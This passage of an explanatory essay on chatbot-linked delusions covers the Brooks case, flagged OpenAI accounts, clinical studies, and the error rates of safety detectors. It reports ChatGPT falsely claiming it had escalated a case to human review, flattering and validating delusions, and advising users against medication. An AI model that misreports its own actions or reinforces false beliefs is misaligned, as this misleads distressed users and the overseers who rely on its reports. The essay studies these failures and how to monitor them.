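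These percentages come from a single conversation, and Adler noted that the rate of flagging varied between conversations. The chart also doesn't compare Brooks with ordinary users. GPT-4o flattered many users in the spring of 2025, so a check for over-validation might also have flagged many harmless chats about recipes and job applications. The analysis is therefore fairly weak evidence that OpenAI could have distinguished Brooks from other users.

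The classifier results are much stronger as evidence that OpenAI could have detected problems in its chatbot's behavior. All four classifiers assess the chatbot's messages, not the user's, so a flag is not a judgment about anyone's mental health. If a company responds by making the chatbot less flattering, the worst result of a mistake is that someone receives less praise than they would have liked. A company therefore needs far less certainty to act on the first of the three duties, to avoid making a belief worse, than to have someone read a user's chats.

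Brooks's lawyers argue that OpenAI could have interrupted him, because ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted text. A teenager's family makes the same argument about suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. These refusals show that software can stop a conversation without human help, but a request for the full text of a book is far easier to recognise than a delusion.

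Once Brooks had stopped believing, he tried to start a review himself. ChatGPT said that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI "right now". When he doubted this, it said that his distressed language had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had manually added another. A few hours later it described the case as a "high-severity incident" awaiting human review. None of this was true, and Adler points out that ChatGPT can neither request a human review nor see whether an automatic flag exists. Its claims were so insistent that Adler wondered whether it had gained the ability since he left OpenAI, and he wrote to the company to check.

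A false assurance like this can do harm, since a user who thinks help is coming may stop looking for it. Another distressed user Adler mentions, who died in April 2025, believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

His proposals to AI companies follow from failures like these:

- Give the chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features, and test regularly whether it describes them honestly.
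- Staff the support team so that a report like Brooks's reaches somebody who can deal with it.
- Run the safety classifiers, and act on what they find.
- Nudge users to end very long chats and start new ones.
- Make the chatbot slower to end its replies with a follow-up question.

The first and last of these need no monitoring, and a company could adopt them for every user. New chats would help less than they once did, because cross-session memory can carry the story into them. Better support is the expensive measure. Adler grants that OpenAI receives an enormous volume of questions and that many of its support staff are not equipped for users in crisis. But Brooks had written to say that he was a victim of psychological harm and had attached the evidence, so the company did not need a detection system to find him.

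### When OpenAI had already flagged the account

Two of the best-documented disputes began in the summer of 2025. In both, OpenAI's systems detected the user, and the disagreement is about what the company did next.

The first case is that of Jane Doe's former boyfriend, whose account OpenAI closed for activity related to mass-casualty weapons. Edelson PC, the law firm representing Doe, quotes the emails that followed. He appealed on 28 August, and the same day OpenAI upheld the ban "after carefully reviewing" his account and said it would consider no further appeals. The next day it apologised and let him back in, but neither email explained the reason for its decision.

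His emails then gave OpenAI a much plainer warning than the flag had. He demanded compensation and sent the safety team a link to a report in which ChatGPT had scored Doe's character under her full name. The safety team replied on 31 August, asking him to check that he was logged in to the right account. He begged them to phone him, called it a matter of life or death, and wrote that he was producing 215 scientific papers so fast he had no time to read them. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI restored his paid subscription.

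That email reads as manic, and finding it did not require a classifier. It is less clear whether the reviewer in August had equally strong evidence. Edelson PC says that the account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", but the screenshot showing that title dates from about 25 September, almost a month after the review, so the reviewer may never have seen it.

The reversal may also have done harm. The user now had the company's written apology for what he called a false accusation. Edelson PC argues that this strengthened his belief that he and ChatGPT were right and everyone else was wrong.

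The second dispute concerns violence rather than false beliefs. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and then six people at a school. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. It banned the account but did not tell the police, and Canadian rules did not require it to, as Law360 Canada's *OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports. OpenAI says it did not know about the attacker's second account until after the shooting.

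On 21 September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco federal court over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) sets out the main allegations. The province says that a warning to the police could have prevented the attack. Citing what whistleblowers told the Wall Street Journal, it also says that members of the safety team recommended a warning but Altman and other leaders overruled them. It wants damages towards the costs of recovery, including a new school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

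Victims' families give a more detailed account in their own lawsuits. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and urged the company to alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, then allegedly overruled them (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)). If so, detection and human review both worked, and the failure came in the final decision, made by a team responsible for the company's reputation.

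Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the threat looked in June 2025. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat history. OpenAI has said that it refers a user to the police only when there is "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in The Post Millennial's *OpenAI failed to disclose Canadian trans shooter's ChatGPT history*. The attack came about eight months after the flag. A threat that far ahead may be credible but not imminent, so it might not have met OpenAI's threshold.

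A lower threshold for calling the police would also carry risks. On the day Alex Taylor died, he told ChatGPT that he meant to provoke the police into shooting him. After an altercation with him, his father called the police, hoping to get him a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead. A company that called the police about frightened, deluded users would sometimes cause similar confrontations, and it would know much less about the user than a father would.

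These two cases can't show how often OpenAI's reviewers fail, because cases in which the company flagged an account and handled it well seldom reach a court or a newspaper. They do show that the company must also respond well after it notices a problem. A ban is a limited safeguard because the user can open another account, and the company then has to recognise the same person again.

For users like Nora and Brooks, companies have few options between a break reminder and these drastic measures. Nobody would call the police over Nora's belief about eleven boundary stones, and closing her account would take away the chatbot but not the belief. She would need a reviewer to do something in between, such as switching her to a less flattering model and perhaps having a person message her. No company is known to offer this kind of help for false beliefs.

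### Engagement, expertise, numbers and open models

A company that monitors its users has a commercial interest in what it finds. An article in Psychiatric Times (2025) argued that the industry's highest priority has been engagement, meaning time spent with the chatbot. Eight US states made a similar allegation when they sued OpenAI in October 2026. They say it built ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing their delusions (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)).

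Within about a week of Brooks's first question on the theory, ChatGPT urged him to pay for a subscription so that they could collaborate "almost like lab partners". This is awkward for the case for company monitoring, because a classifier checking for trouble would have scanned the same conversation in which the company's chatbot was promoting a subscription.

A company's financial incentives to intervene are mixed. Under a flat monthly fee, someone who chats for 14 hours a day uses more computing power than a lighter user but brings in no more money. Still, the company wants that person to keep subscribing, and the protests over GPT-4o showed that many users would rather keep an agreeable model than have a safer one. Dozens of private lawsuits now make neglect expensive, which may push companies to act. However, the lawsuits also reward measures that protect the company, such as displaying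 a helpline number, whether or not those measures help the user.

Outsiders have few ways to check which kind of action a company is taking. They can test a model by talking to it, as Moore and colleagues did, but they can't see how many accounts the company flagged last week or what happened to them. Adler, quoted in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, has warned that companies tend to publish what reflects well on them. Georgetown Law (2025) says that OpenAI has not described in detail how it identifies problem conversations, and that it is unclear how independent its advising clinicians are. A company could address much of this by publishing the number of flags, reviews and outcomes for each type of risk, and by letting an outside auditor check a sample.

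An employee reviewing a queue of accounts will often be unable to tell whether a user's belief is a delusion. The employee sees what the user typed, but not whether the user slept, kept their job or has been ill before. Even the psychiatrist who read Brooks's chats and the therapist who later met him reached different conclusions. The employee can more reliably judge whether the chatbot is encouraging a claim that it has no grounds for.

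Reviewers would also have a great many accounts to read. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 93,000 hours a week, which would require some 2,300 full-time employees. But Brooks's million-word transcript alone would take about 67 hours to read at an ordinary pace.

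The true number could be higher. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* argues that 0.07% is at least ten times too low to match how common these conditions are in the general population. Either the detector misses many people, or most people who are ill don't show it in their chats. Reviewers would have more work only if the first explanation is right and the detector improves.

Human reviewers could not read everyone's conversations, but they could read the most worrying cases. If software ranked the accounts and people read only the top 1%, they would have about 5,600 accounts to review each week. That would take 23 full-time reviewers at ten minutes per account, or about 140 at an hour per account. A company of OpenAI's size could afford either. But the software would then make nearly all the decisions, and a user whose false belief grew without obvious signs could remain in the unreviewed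 99% for weeks.

Finally, some chatbots have no company monitoring them. Developers of open-weight models publish the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its replies, so anyone can download and run it. If Nora ran one on her own computer, no company could store her chats, run a classifier on them, or switch her to a different model. The developer could protect her only through how it trained the model before release.

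If an open-weight model runs on another company's website rather than on a user's own computer, that company could monitor it. People who run a chatbot at home usually do so deliberately, some for privacy and others because they are tired of a company's safeguards. A user who believes that OpenAI has imprisoned or silenced a conscious being has an unusually strong reason to do the same.

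## The case for people outside the company: clinicians, families and chosen contacts

Even if no company monitored Nora's chatbot, her sister could still notice that she had stopped phoning, and her doctor could ask how she was sleeping, without either of them needing to see her messages.

They would also be better able to judge what the belief means. Whether a belief is a delusion depends on the person's history, sleep, behaviour and culture, and much of that never gets into a chat. Suppose two users type identical messages saying that their ancestors have left them a message. One grew up in a family where people often say such things, sleeps well and goes to work the next morning. The other has never mentioned ancestors before and has not slept since Sunday. Morrin warns that nobody can reliably read a mental state from a transcript, because someone who is agitated and rigid can use similar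 words to someone who is settled and open to doubt.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who asked a chatbot about past lives and ancestral practices and received replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. Her parents took her to hospital after a week in which she had a cold, did not sleep at all, behaved bizarrely and was confused on and off. Staff found that she had a racing pulse and a slight fever and was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Fever with confusion can be a sign of a physical illness that affects the brain, so the doctors investigated her physical health extensively. Someone reading only the chat would probably not have known about the fever.

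Only clinicians can treat someone who turns out to be ill. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who took a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total and talked intensely with GPT-4o. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. His partner and a friend went with him to the emergency department, where he turned down the antipsychotic olanzapine, partly on ChatGPT's advice.

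The doctors judged that he could not decide about admission himself and detained him under the Mental Health Act, which in England and Wales allows up to 28 days for assessment and treatment. On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine. Staff gave him sleep medication and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan, and his family limited his laptop use. After two weeks he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas had faded, though he later spent six more weeks in a private unit. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were a more likely cause than the chatbot. Their view matters to the debate about whether chatbots cause psychosis, but he needed hospital care whatever the cause.

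### What clinicians have recorded

Several published cases concern people with no earlier psychosis. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and gradually moved on to personal matters. Within eight weeks he believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and that he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. He contacted several politicians before voluntarily entering a psychiatric ward. Seven months after discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

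Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, concludes that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The man's case fits that conclusion, since he used no drugs and neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness. But a first manic episode often occurs in early adulthood, and one case can't show whether he would have had his anyway. The 26-year-old woman in *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) also had no history of psychosis or mania. She relapsed after stopping her medication.

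Østergaard's team searched the psychiatric records of a Danish region of about 1.4 million people for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings. The records included 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. Two researchers independently read the 181 matching notes, which concerned 126 patients. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients, and delusions were the main problem for 11 of those 38. They also found 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, for example as company or to learn about their condition.

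These numbers are probably far too low. Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, but chatbots appeared in the notes of only about one patient in 430 because staff did not routinely ask about them. Aarhus University's *New research* describes the cases as only the tip of the iceberg. But a note that a patient got worse while using a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot was the cause.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They started with 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They searched the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder for AI-related words, then read the matches. Of the 73 patients left, 17 had used AI harmlessly, for things like recipes. Another 28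 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. In the remaining 28, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse.

Bergson and colleagues sorted those last 28 patients by Torous's four roles. The chatbot amplified existing or emerging symptoms in 18 cases, was the object of the delusion in six, and was a catalyst, setting off symptoms in a previously healthy person, in only three. This supports Torous's view that catalyst cases are very rare, at least among people who reach a hospital.

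Of the 28 people, 17 were in their first psychotic episode. Julia Sheffield, who worked on the study, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about strange new experiences, and a chatbot always gives one. These 17 would not yet have had a doctor treating them for psychosis. But 24 of the 28 had a history of outpatient treatment, so at least 13 of the 17 did too. Many of them may have had a clinician who could have asked about chatbots before the crisis.

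The 28 patients make up 0.013% of everyone who received care. Bergson and colleagues say this converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but their figure counts patients whose clinicians made a note over more than three years, while OpenAI's counts users whom software flagged in a single week. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that one Vanderbilt psychologist told the New York Times about seven patients in a single year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. Seven is a quarter of the number the search found across the whole centre, so either the cases cluster around a few specialists or many are missing from the notes.

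A June 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association gives a much higher figure, but it is a share of psychologists, not patients. More than 1,200 psychologists responded, and 15% said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions in connection with chatbots. A psychologist could say yes on the basis of one such patient, and "distorted thinking" could include a depressed patient's conviction that everyone dislikes them.

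Families supply evidence that hospital records lack. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from users and the rest from people who knew them, mostly close relatives and partners. Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 reports. Of those, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 35 persecutory ones, and in 50 the chatbot had supported the beliefs.

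Even these raters agreed only 71% of the time on whether a report described delusions. Many of the accounts were short and left out how firmly the person held the belief, which a clinician would ask about in person. Nobody verified the reports, and they came from people who had chosen to report harm, so they can't show how common such harm is.

### Asking about chatbots

The simplest proposal is for clinicians to ask patients how they use chatbots, as Østergaard, Sheffield and the American Psychological Association all recommend. InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises* reports that Shaddy Saba of New York University compares this to asking about alcohol or drugs, and stresses that the therapist shouldn't sound disapproving. In the survey of psychologists, 77% said their patients used AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say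 their patients use AI*.

Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, offer clinicians a structure for the conversation. The letters of AWARE stand for five topics. If Nora saw a psychiatrist, she might give answers like these:

| Topic | What the clinician explores | What Nora might say |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | How much she uses the chatbot, and in what way | Every evening, until three most nights |
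| Why | What need it meets | Nobody else is interested in the stones |
| Attachment | What the chatbot means to her emotionally | It understands her better than her sister does |
| Reality and risk | Whether it affects her beliefs, judgement, treatment or safety | The stones carry a message for her, and she may spend her pension on printing it |
| Effect on functioning | What has changed in her daily life and relationships | She is tired, and she has stopped phoning her sister |

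A psychiatrist would learn more from these answers in ten minutes than from any one of Nora's chats, and could follow them up. Hudon and colleagues present AWARE as a guide for interviews and teaching. They have not validated it and do not intend it as a screening test.

Clinicians who ask about chatbot use depend on what patients tell them. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that some patients mention the chatbot but not what they told it. Nora might well say that she uses it "for local history". The parents of the 13-year-old learned what she had been discussing only after they took away her phone and found thousands of messages going back three months.

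### Plans made in advance

A person who has had psychosis can prepare for a relapse while they are well. Psychiatric patients already do this with relapse-prevention plans, which list early warning signs and what to do about them. In *Delusions by design*, Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians and patients write a similar digital safety plan and give part of it to the chatbot as instructions. According to MindSite News' *AI Fuels Psychosis. Here’s How Therapists Can Help Clients Protect Themselves* (2025), the plan would record the content and themes of earlier delusions and the person's warning signs, and give the chatbot permission to intervene gently if the same pattern returned.

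Intervention is normally difficult because a chatbot has to guess whether talk of a secret message is fiction, faith or illness. With a plan, the patient would already have explained what such talk has meant before. The objection that intervening is paternalistic would also be much weaker, since the chatbot would be following the user's own wishes. However, the patient could delete the instructions once they began to feel that they had never been ill.

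The plan assumes that the person will keep using a chatbot, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) notes that the researchers do not recommend avoiding AI. Østergaard, however, urges caution for anyone with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The "no ChatGPT" rule in Shah and Morrin's case was stricter, but it began while the man was acutely ill, and he agreed to keep following it after he left the ward.

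The main weakness is that few people would have such a plan when they needed it. Of the 95 people who reported their own experience to the Human Line Project, only eight had a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Neither Brooks nor the man who believed he could beat the tariffs had a psychiatric history, so nobody would have written a plan for them.

### Reporting cases and donating transcripts

Clinicians have no standard way to report a suspected case. In Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), psychiatrist Allen Frances and student Ramos want regulators to treat chatbots rather like medicines, with testing before release and public reporting of every adverse effect afterwards. As a more modest first step, Østergaard asks mental health staff to publish case reports with their patients' consent, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for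 research on AI chatbots*.

Morrin proposes a system that clinicians would run in four steps:

1. A clinician who suspects that a chatbot played a part in an episode files a brief report.
2. The patient is free to donate the transcript.
3. Researchers link it to the patient's health record, including admissions, detentions, changes of medication and self-harm.
4. They compare what happened in the chats with what happened to the patient.

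Chat logs linked to treatment records could show whether a user slept, recovered or went to hospital after the chats, which DelusionEval and similar tests cannot show. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford have planned a study comparing patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

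A transcript can give clinicians details that a patient's own account may leave out. Shah and Morrin's patient gave them one that covered the period from his drug use to his wait in the emergency department. In it, ChatGPT sensibly told him to get enough sleep and not to quit his job without a plan. But when he asked about mania, it told him that he was not broken but expanding. From his account alone, the doctors would have known that ChatGPT had encouraged him, but probably not that it had mixed good advice with bad.

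A reporting system would mostly help future users. By the time a clinician files a report, the patient is already ill.

### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

OpenAI has built one link between the chatbot and the people around a user. In May 2026 it introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature for adults, which extended to them a kind of alert that parents of teenagers could already receive. heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* adds that it is available in most countries, but only for personal accounts. OpenAI describes the process as follows:

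1. **Nomination.** The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, in ChatGPT's settings.
2. **Acceptance.** That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can choose someone else.
3. **Detection.** Automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. **Warning to the user.** ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
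5. **Human review.** A small, specially trained team looks at the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
6. **Notice.** If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text or in the app. It says that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in and links to advice on how to do so. It includes no transcript or details of the chat.

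The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

This design handles suicide risk thoughtfully. The user chooses the contact while well and gets a chance to speak first, and a person checks each alert before it goes out. But it doesn't cover false beliefs. Of the Human Line Project's reports, 102 described delusions, while only 11 mentioned suicidal thoughts and four described a suicide. Some reports may have left out suicidal thoughts, but a trigger limited to self-harm would probably miss most of these users.

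OpenAI could extend the feature to false beliefs, but it would have to change what the notice says as well as what triggers it. A sister who reads that self-harm came up knows what to worry about and roughly what to do. Nora's sister would learn almost nothing from a notice that a concerning belief came up, since she has already heard about the stones and objected. To be useful, the notice would have to say that Nora had become much more certain or was about to spend her pension, which would disclose far more of her private conversation. The warning in step 4 could also backfire with a user who already believed that people were watching.

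OpenAI also describes no way for a trusted contact to reply to an alert, though someone like Brooks's brother, who had already noticed the problem, needs a way to tell the company. Jane Doe reported her former boyfriend to OpenAI, which by her account never followed up. A contact the user had already approved would be more credible than a stranger, so adding a reply button might be more useful than sending another alert.

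### Helplines and peer groups

ChatGPT also shows local helplines, including the American crisis line 988, when a user seems to be in danger. A helpline is free and quick to reach, and the person who answers can ask questions, but the user has to want help, as a desperate person plausibly would. A banner offering crisis support would make no sense to Nora in her second week, because she believes this is the best thing that has ever happened to her. Most of the delusions in the Human Line Project's reports were of this exalted kind. A frightened user like Soelberg might have wanted to talk to someone, but possibly to the police about a poisoning rather than to a helpline.

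The Human Line Project, based in Montreal, is a support group for people who have been through such episodes and for those close to them. Chandra and colleagues report that it had documented almost 300 cases. Someone who once believed they had broken the world's encryption may be easier to listen to than a doctor, because they know how convincing such a belief feels, and they can tell a newcomer that the shame passes.

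But people generally look for such a group after they have begun to doubt, since anyone who reports that a chatbot harmed them has already lost at least some trust in it. During the episode, the group is probably more useful to the family. Nora's sister could learn from other relatives that they have been through the same thing, and perhaps how they kept in touch with someone who would talk about nothing else. Nobody appears to have tested whether peer support shortens an episode or prevents another.

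### When the user or the family sees nothing wrong

Clinicians and helplines mostly wait for people to come to them, and many people with delusions see no reason to seek help. Shah and Morrin's patient recalled believing that he was thinking more clearly than ever and starting to ignore his family, friends and doctors. About 60% of the Human Line Project's reports from relatives and friends described a loss of insight, meaning that the person did not recognise that anything was wrong, compared with about 22% of the reports from users themselves. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people who lack insight are less likely to report it, but also that relatives may be reporting more severe cases.

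That difference is a good argument for listening to families, but it also suggests that the person who sees the problem best may have no power to act. An adult can refuse to see a doctor, and doctors can override the refusal only in serious cases. Nora is cheerful and harming nobody, so her case would very probably not qualify.

The chatbot can also turn the user against the people who object. *Lost in Delusion* lists cases from court filings and the press. In one, a chatbot reportedly told a man to stop his prescribed medication and portrayed his parents as dangerous. In another, a woman whose schizophrenia was well controlled by treatment reportedly stopped her medication after a chatbot told her she did not have the illness, so having a clinician was not enough to protect her.

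Many other users have no clinician and would have to find one. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* describes a gap between the high demand for psychotherapy and the limited supply of therapists, which is one reason people turn to chatbots. Brooks's belief lasted about three weeks, so if he had asked for help in the first week and waited a month for an appointment, he would have met the therapist after it was over. An emergency department is faster, but it is better suited to someone who has not slept for six nights than to someone who is writing a book about boundary stones.

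Finally, the people closest to a user may share the false belief or be the subject of it. Brooks could well have nominated as his trusted contact his best friend, Louis, who also came to believe in the discoveries. Soelberg's most obvious choice would have been his mother, whom he lived with and suspected of trying to poison him. A notice from OpenAI might have warned her, but if he had learned of it, he could easily have taken it as proof that she and the company were working together.

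## How many false alarms detection would cause

A notice about Soelberg would have concerned a man who was seriously ill, but many notices about false beliefs would concern people who were fine. Even an accurate detector flags many people without the problem when the problem is rare. Three numbers determine its precision, which is the share of flagged users who are real cases. The base rate is the share of all users who have the problem. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of users without the problem that it leaves unflagged. A company needs to know the detector's precision before it decides what to do about a flag.

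### What the prevalence figures count

OpenAI published the best-known base rate in October 2025. The nearest equivalent for Claude comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

| Source | Figure | Share of what | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.07% | Users active in a given week | Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania |
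| OpenAI | 0.01% | Messages | The same |
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% | Conversations | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality |
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.048% | Conversations | Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief |

In the Anthropic study, a small model first discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 on a scale from none to severe. "Severe potential" describes what the chatbot did, for example confirming a delusional belief or making up information. The 0.048% figure counts only conversations with evidence from the user, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes, ending a relationship or preparing a public announcement.

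Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of belief in all of the roughly 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential, which were 0.48% of the total. About one in ten of these contained signs that the user had been convinced. Those conversations make up the 0.048%, which is therefore not a subset of the 0.076%.

The 0.07% is a share of users and the 0.076% is a share of conversations, so their similarity doesn't mean that they agree. Suppose that every Claude user had ten conversations that week. The share of users with a severe conversation would be 0.076% if all ten of each affected user's conversations were severe, and 0.76% if no user had more than one. The study didn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so its data don't show which figure is closer.

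Neither company measured how common delusional spirals are. The distortions in the Claude conversations were most often about what somebody else was thinking, such as whether an acquaintance's choice of emoji revealed hidden love. A chatbot that answers "100%" misleads the user, but few psychiatrists would call the resulting belief a delusion. OpenAI's figure is too narrow rather than too broad. It covers emergencies, so it could easily leave out Nora, who is cheerful and coherent and has spent nothing yet.

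No company appears to have published a newer estimate. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes what is evidently the Vanderbilt study, which counted only patients whose clinicians had mentioned a chatbot in their notes.

### The arithmetic for a million users

OpenAI's 0.07% is the most convenient figure to calculate with because it is a percentage of people. Among a million weekly users, it implies 700 real cases and 999,300 others. A detector with 90% sensitivity would flag 630 of the 700. The results then depend almost entirely on its specificity. All the error rates here are assumptions, since nobody has published real ones for this kind of detector.

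| Assumed specificity | Real cases flagged | Harmless users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | About 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | About 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | About 86% |

With the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in October 2025, a detector that correctly cleared 99% of unaffected users would still flag about eight million of them every week. It would also flag 504,000 real cases and miss 56,000, so 94 of every 100 people it flagged would be unaffected. If it correctly cleared 99.9%, false alarms would fall to about 800,000 a week, but it would still miss 56,000 real cases.

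Finding every real case would raise precision only from 5.9% to 6.5% in the first row. A higher base rate would help much more. If OpenAI's estimate is ten times too low, as one critic has argued, the same detector would have a precision of about 39%. A company could get a similar effect by running the detector only on users at higher risk, such as those who chat for many hours a night, but it would then miss people like Nora until they started staying up late.

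OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

It is hard to say which row of the table is realistic. The Anthropic classifier rated only 0.076% of conversations as severe, so even if all those ratings were wrong, it wrongly flagged fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which shows that a specificity of 99.9% per conversation is achievable. But any detector can reach a high specificity by flagging almost nothing, and Sharma and colleagues don't know how many severe conversations theirs missed. Their first filter alone discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe on at least one of the study's measures.

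Other results are much worse. Moore and colleagues checked their labelling model on 280 randomly chosen messages. The model had flagged 49 of them, and human raters disagreed with 30 of those flags. Its specificity was about 88% and its sensitivity 76%. The check covered all 28 of their codes, not just delusions, and it tested single messages, so it is weak evidence of how well software could judge a whole account. But a detector with the same error rates for users would wrongly flag about 118,000 of the million, and fewer than one in 200 of its flags would be right.

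Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built detectors for eight things a chatbot might do, such as claiming to be conscious or presenting itself as better than human company. Their best system flagged 14.9% of the replies in the DelusionEval conversations and 1.5% of the replies in a sample of ordinary chats, so a flag was about ten times as common in the delusional conversations. If a single flag of this kind were used to pick out users, the chance that a flagged user was a real case would be about 0.7%, compared with 0.07% for users overall. In the first row of the table above, a flag is 90 times as common among real cases as among harmless users, so that row may be optimistic.

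The comparison is slightly unfair to Akpinar and colleagues, who designed their system to monitor chatbots and warn against using it to judge any particular user. The system reads only the chatbot's replies. It did well for its intended purpose, with human checkers agreeing with 96.6% of its flags on a small set of public examples from delusional chats. Precision fell to about 76% on conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. Precision depends on the conversations used to measure it, so a company can't expect a figure from a test set full of delusions to hold for ordinary users.

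Sensitivity is even harder to measure, because someone has to find the cases that the detector missed. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, looked for missed cases of suicide and self-harm risk, not false beliefs. They drew 600 conversations at random from 20,000 and gave them to clinicians who did not know how the software had classified them. If reviewers find no missed cases among *n* conversations, the true rate of missed cases is very probably below 3/*n*, or 0.5% for 600 conversations.

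That limit is useful for a common problem, but it is seven times OpenAI's base rate for psychosis and mania. A random sample of 600 users would most likely contain no real cases. Clinicians would have to assess about 143,000 people to find 100 cases and see how many the detector had caught.

### Requiring a second flag

One remedy is to wait until the detector has flagged a user in two separate weeks. If its mistakes were independent and its specificity were 99%, only 1% of the 9,993 harmless users, or about 100, would get a second flag. If 90% of the 630 real cases also got one, 567 would remain, and precision would rise from 6% to 85%.

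But the mistakes aren't independent. A novelist whose plot involves secret messages will probably be working on the same plot next week, and the detector will raise another false alarm for the same reason. The next table shows how quickly the benefit disappears.

| Chance that a wrongly flagged user gets a second flag | Harmless users with two flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 100 | 85% |
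| 7.3% | 729 | 44% |
| 50% | 4,997 | 10% |
| 90% | 8,994 | 6% |

In the last row, the second flag achieves nothing, because it removes harmless users and real cases at the same rate.

The 7.3% is based on a finding by Akpinar and colleagues that after their system flagged a behaviour in one reply, it was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to flag the same behaviour in the next. These were consecutive replies, not separate weeks, and many of the flags were correct, so a company can't use the finding to work out which row applies to it. The finding does show that the first row is much too optimistic for flags that come close together.

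The share of harmless users flagged over a year depends on whether the detector keeps making the same mistakes. If it wrongly flagged a new random 1% of harmless users each week, about 41% of them would be flagged at least once in a year. If it flagged the same 1% each time, no one else would be affected, but those people would be flagged every week. Deleting old flags would protect users who are flagged only occasionally, but a novelist whose book is flagged every week would need a way to tell the company that it is a novel.

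A better second test would check for something different from the first. In Nora's case, the first test might check for a claim that a message is meant for her, and the second for a change over several weeks, such as her doubts disappearing. A novelist's characters can grow more certain too, but the novelist will usually also discuss chapters, endings and whether the sister is believable.

### How well anyone can label a case

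All these calculations assume that someone can tell which users are real cases. People who have tried disagree a good deal, even about single messages.

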